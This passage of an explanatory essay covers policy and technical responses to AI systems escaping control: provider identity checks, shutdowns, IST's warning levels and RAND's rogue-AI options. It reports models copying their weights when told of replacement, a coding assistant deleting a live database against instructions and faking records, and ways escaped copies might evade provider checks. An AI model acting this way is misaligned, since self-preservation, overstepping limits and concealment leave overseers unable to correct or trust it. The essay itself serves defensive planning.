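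There are reasons to doubt that Congress will pass a strong law soon. In early 2025, RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American experts three times about 11 kinds of measure. The experts were not very optimistic about most of the measures, and became more sceptical with each round. The survey took place before the incidents of 2026 and the November elections, which gave Democrats both houses from January. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature. The industry is also lobbying for its own version. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a leaked draft from Anthropic is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the draft's wording on state laws.

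Britain wants countries to agree on principles for AI, and Andy Burnham has indicated that a dedicated British AI bill should come afterwards. In a statement on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office reported his warning that AI may be close to improving itself without human direction. He called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

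The compact is only a proposal so far, and "human control" will need the same sort of definition as "approval" in the Beijing statement. Countries may also disagree about how urgent it is. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk.

### What computing providers could do

An AI system that leaves its developer's computers has to run on someone else's. If it rents one, the computing provider can see who the customer claims to be, which chips they are using and whether they have paid, but normally can't see what they are training. This gives providers three useful powers that don't require them to understand AI.

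They can check identity before renting out powerful chips. Models had trouble with such checks in *RepliBench*, but a system needs only one provider to accept it. Suppose ten providers each reject 90% of false identities. An agent that tries them all, with independent results, gets through somewhere with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If the providers shared their rejections, so that the first refusal applied at all of them, the chance would drop to 10%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from cooperation between providers, which is also the hardest part to arrange because they compete for customers and must protect their data. An agent that persuaded a real person to open the account would still pass the check.

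Providers can also report very large training runs, which would help governments enforce the registration that the Beijing statement proposes. An H100 chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 69 million hours to reach California's threshold, and ten thousand of them would take more than nine months. Few jobs would be that large, so officials could examine each one. But a rule that also covered jobs as small as the accounts agent's retraining would give officials more ordinary commercial jobs than they could examine.

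The third power is to turn the machine off. If the copy rents its computer, the provider can do this by cutting off service when the bill goes unpaid. A copy with $500, renting a chip that costs $24 to $48 a day, would have roughly 10 to 20 days to find an income. If the copy has stolen its computing power, the provider needs a complaint from the paying customer or another reason to look, such as a chip that suddenly runs at full load all night. The provider should save the contents of the disk before wiping it, because the copy's notes may show where other copies are.

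Companies that sell access to models have even more of this power, because they can stop all of an agent's copies, wherever their files are, by closing the accounts the copies use. But a thousand copies may look like a thousand unrelated customers, so they could be hard to find.

NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* points out that disconnecting a user from a data centre, or shutting the data centre down, works well for AI systems hosted there. Local devices are harder to shut down, because whoever sends the command needs remote access and the user must not have disabled the switch. When Zhou and Freeman ran a model across 15 television boxes, there was no cloud account to close. The manufacturer might be able to remove the software with an update, if it still issued updates and the copy had not blocked them.

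Public weights also limit all these measures, because the same model can be downloaded again after a provider deletes a copy. For an open-weight model, providers can at best make it expensive and inconvenient to run copies on powerful chips. This is still worth doing because it would push a replicator towards slower machines and weaker models.

### Warning signs

Somebody has to notice an escaped copy before a provider can turn it off. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, borrow a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. In this method, an "indicator" is something analysts decide in advance to watch for, such as troops gathering at a border, and an "indication" is evidence that it is happening.

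They propose seven indicators of loss of control:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation
- drift in a model's behaviour

Self-retraining is classed as a form of drift. The suggested signs of it are unlogged changes to a model, retraining activity and unexpected changes in its parameters. The accounts firm could check for all of these by comparing the fingerprint of the weights in service with that of the approved weights every hour. Unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests and attempts to move data out would be signs that an agent was acquiring resources, which it would need to do before copying itself elsewhere.

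Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine the evidence into warning levels from 0 to 5. The right-hand column gives invented examples for self-retraining.

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No signs anywhere | Every model in service matches its approved version |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests | An agent in a laboratory retrains itself without permission |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign | One firm's accounts agent does it |
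| 3 | Several incidents with a consistent pattern, or two signs together | Agents at several firms do it |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, concealment, measurable harm | Agents at many firms do it, hide it and pay the wrong suppliers |
| 5 | Controls and corrections no longer work, with harm on a large scale | Altered agents spread faster than firms can remove them, and payments fail across the economy |

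The levels give engineers and officials a shared vocabulary, but the thresholds are ambiguous. In one of IST's own cases, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite instructions to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 false records. IST finds three indicators in the case, which also involved concealment and measurable harm. Those are most of the conditions for Level 4, but the incident was isolated, which points to Level 2. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say whether a level requires all its conditions to hold at once, and they take no position on the current level.

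IST's indications include an experiment in which several models occasionally copied their weights to another server when given information that they would be replaced. The researchers had staged both the threat and the opportunity, so the experiment belongs at Level 1. Counting it alongside incidents at real companies would make the situation look worse than it is.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge three limits to their framework. Control could be lost in a way that nobody has listed, a system that reaches Level 4 may already be in use on a large scale, and AI systems can act faster than people respond. The framework is also much better suited to a system whose owner is watching it than to a copy on a stranger's machine. The stranger would see a high electricity bill or a slow computer, and both have many causes that are more likely than an escaped AI system.

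RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in 2025 that shows how this uncertainty would affect a government. Participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack. Only in the second turn, set about a week later, did RAND tell them that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for unknown reasons. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying who was responsible was a key need, because the answer would determine how to deal with other countries. A government that wrongly blamed a rival state might retaliate while the agents kept spreading. If the number of copies doubled every three days, there would be about five times as many after a week.

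### Drastic options against a rogue AI

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what a government could do if prevention had failed and an AI that had spread around the world posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND, looked at three measures that one country could in principle carry out quickly by itself: sending a specialised AI against the rogue one, shutting down the global internet, and exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth to create an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer studied them because people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without working through the consequences, as Vermeer says in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*.

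| Option | How it would work | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised AI | Finds copies and disables them | Damage to the machines it enters, and the risk of losing control of it too | It must be better at getting into machines than the rogue AI is at keeping it out |
| Internet shutdown | Stops copies from spreading and communicating | Loss of payments, hospital systems and most communication | The internet has no central switch, and copies already installed keep running |
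| Electromagnetic pulse | Damages electronics and power grids over a wide area | Possibly very many deaths from the loss of power, and a risk of nuclear war | Shielded or distant machines may survive |

The specialised AI, which 112.ua's *How to Stop a Rampant AI* describes as a "killer hunter", would do the least damage if it worked. To reach copies on privately owned machines, it would have to enter them without permission and probably copy itself between them. A government would then be releasing the kind of system that the Beijing statement would forbid, hoping to keep it under better control than the first one. A safer but much slower version would stay on government computers, search for copies from there and leave the owners to remove them.

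An internet shutdown would disable most copies of the Toronto-led team's worm on small devices, because they depended on other machines for their reasoning. A copy with its own weights and chip would keep running. One government could not reliably cut off the whole world, because the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that send traffic around gaps. The people coordinating the response would also lose their own communications. Any surviving copies could start spreading again when the connection came back, so a shutdown would only help if people used the time to find them or fix the flaws the copies were exploiting.

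In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the electromagnetic pulse knocked out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away. Reaching most of the world's computers would require many such explosions, and other nuclear powers might mistake the first one for an attack. The pulses would also be more likely to destroy equipment at hospitals and water companies than a well-shielded data centre, where the most capable copies would probably be. It is hard to imagine this being a sensible response to an AI threat unless the alternative was close to human extinction.

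According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), the study concluded that none of the three offers a reliable solution. All three are also meant for an extreme case. A single copy of the accounts agent on a rented server calls for the sort of response that companies already use against human intruders. The hosting company stops the machine and keeps its disk, and the firm changes every password the agent knew and checks each system it could log in to. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as one of emergency planning. For a small firm, a plan could be as simple as a list of whom to call at each provider and a rehearsal to check that someone there answers the phone at night.
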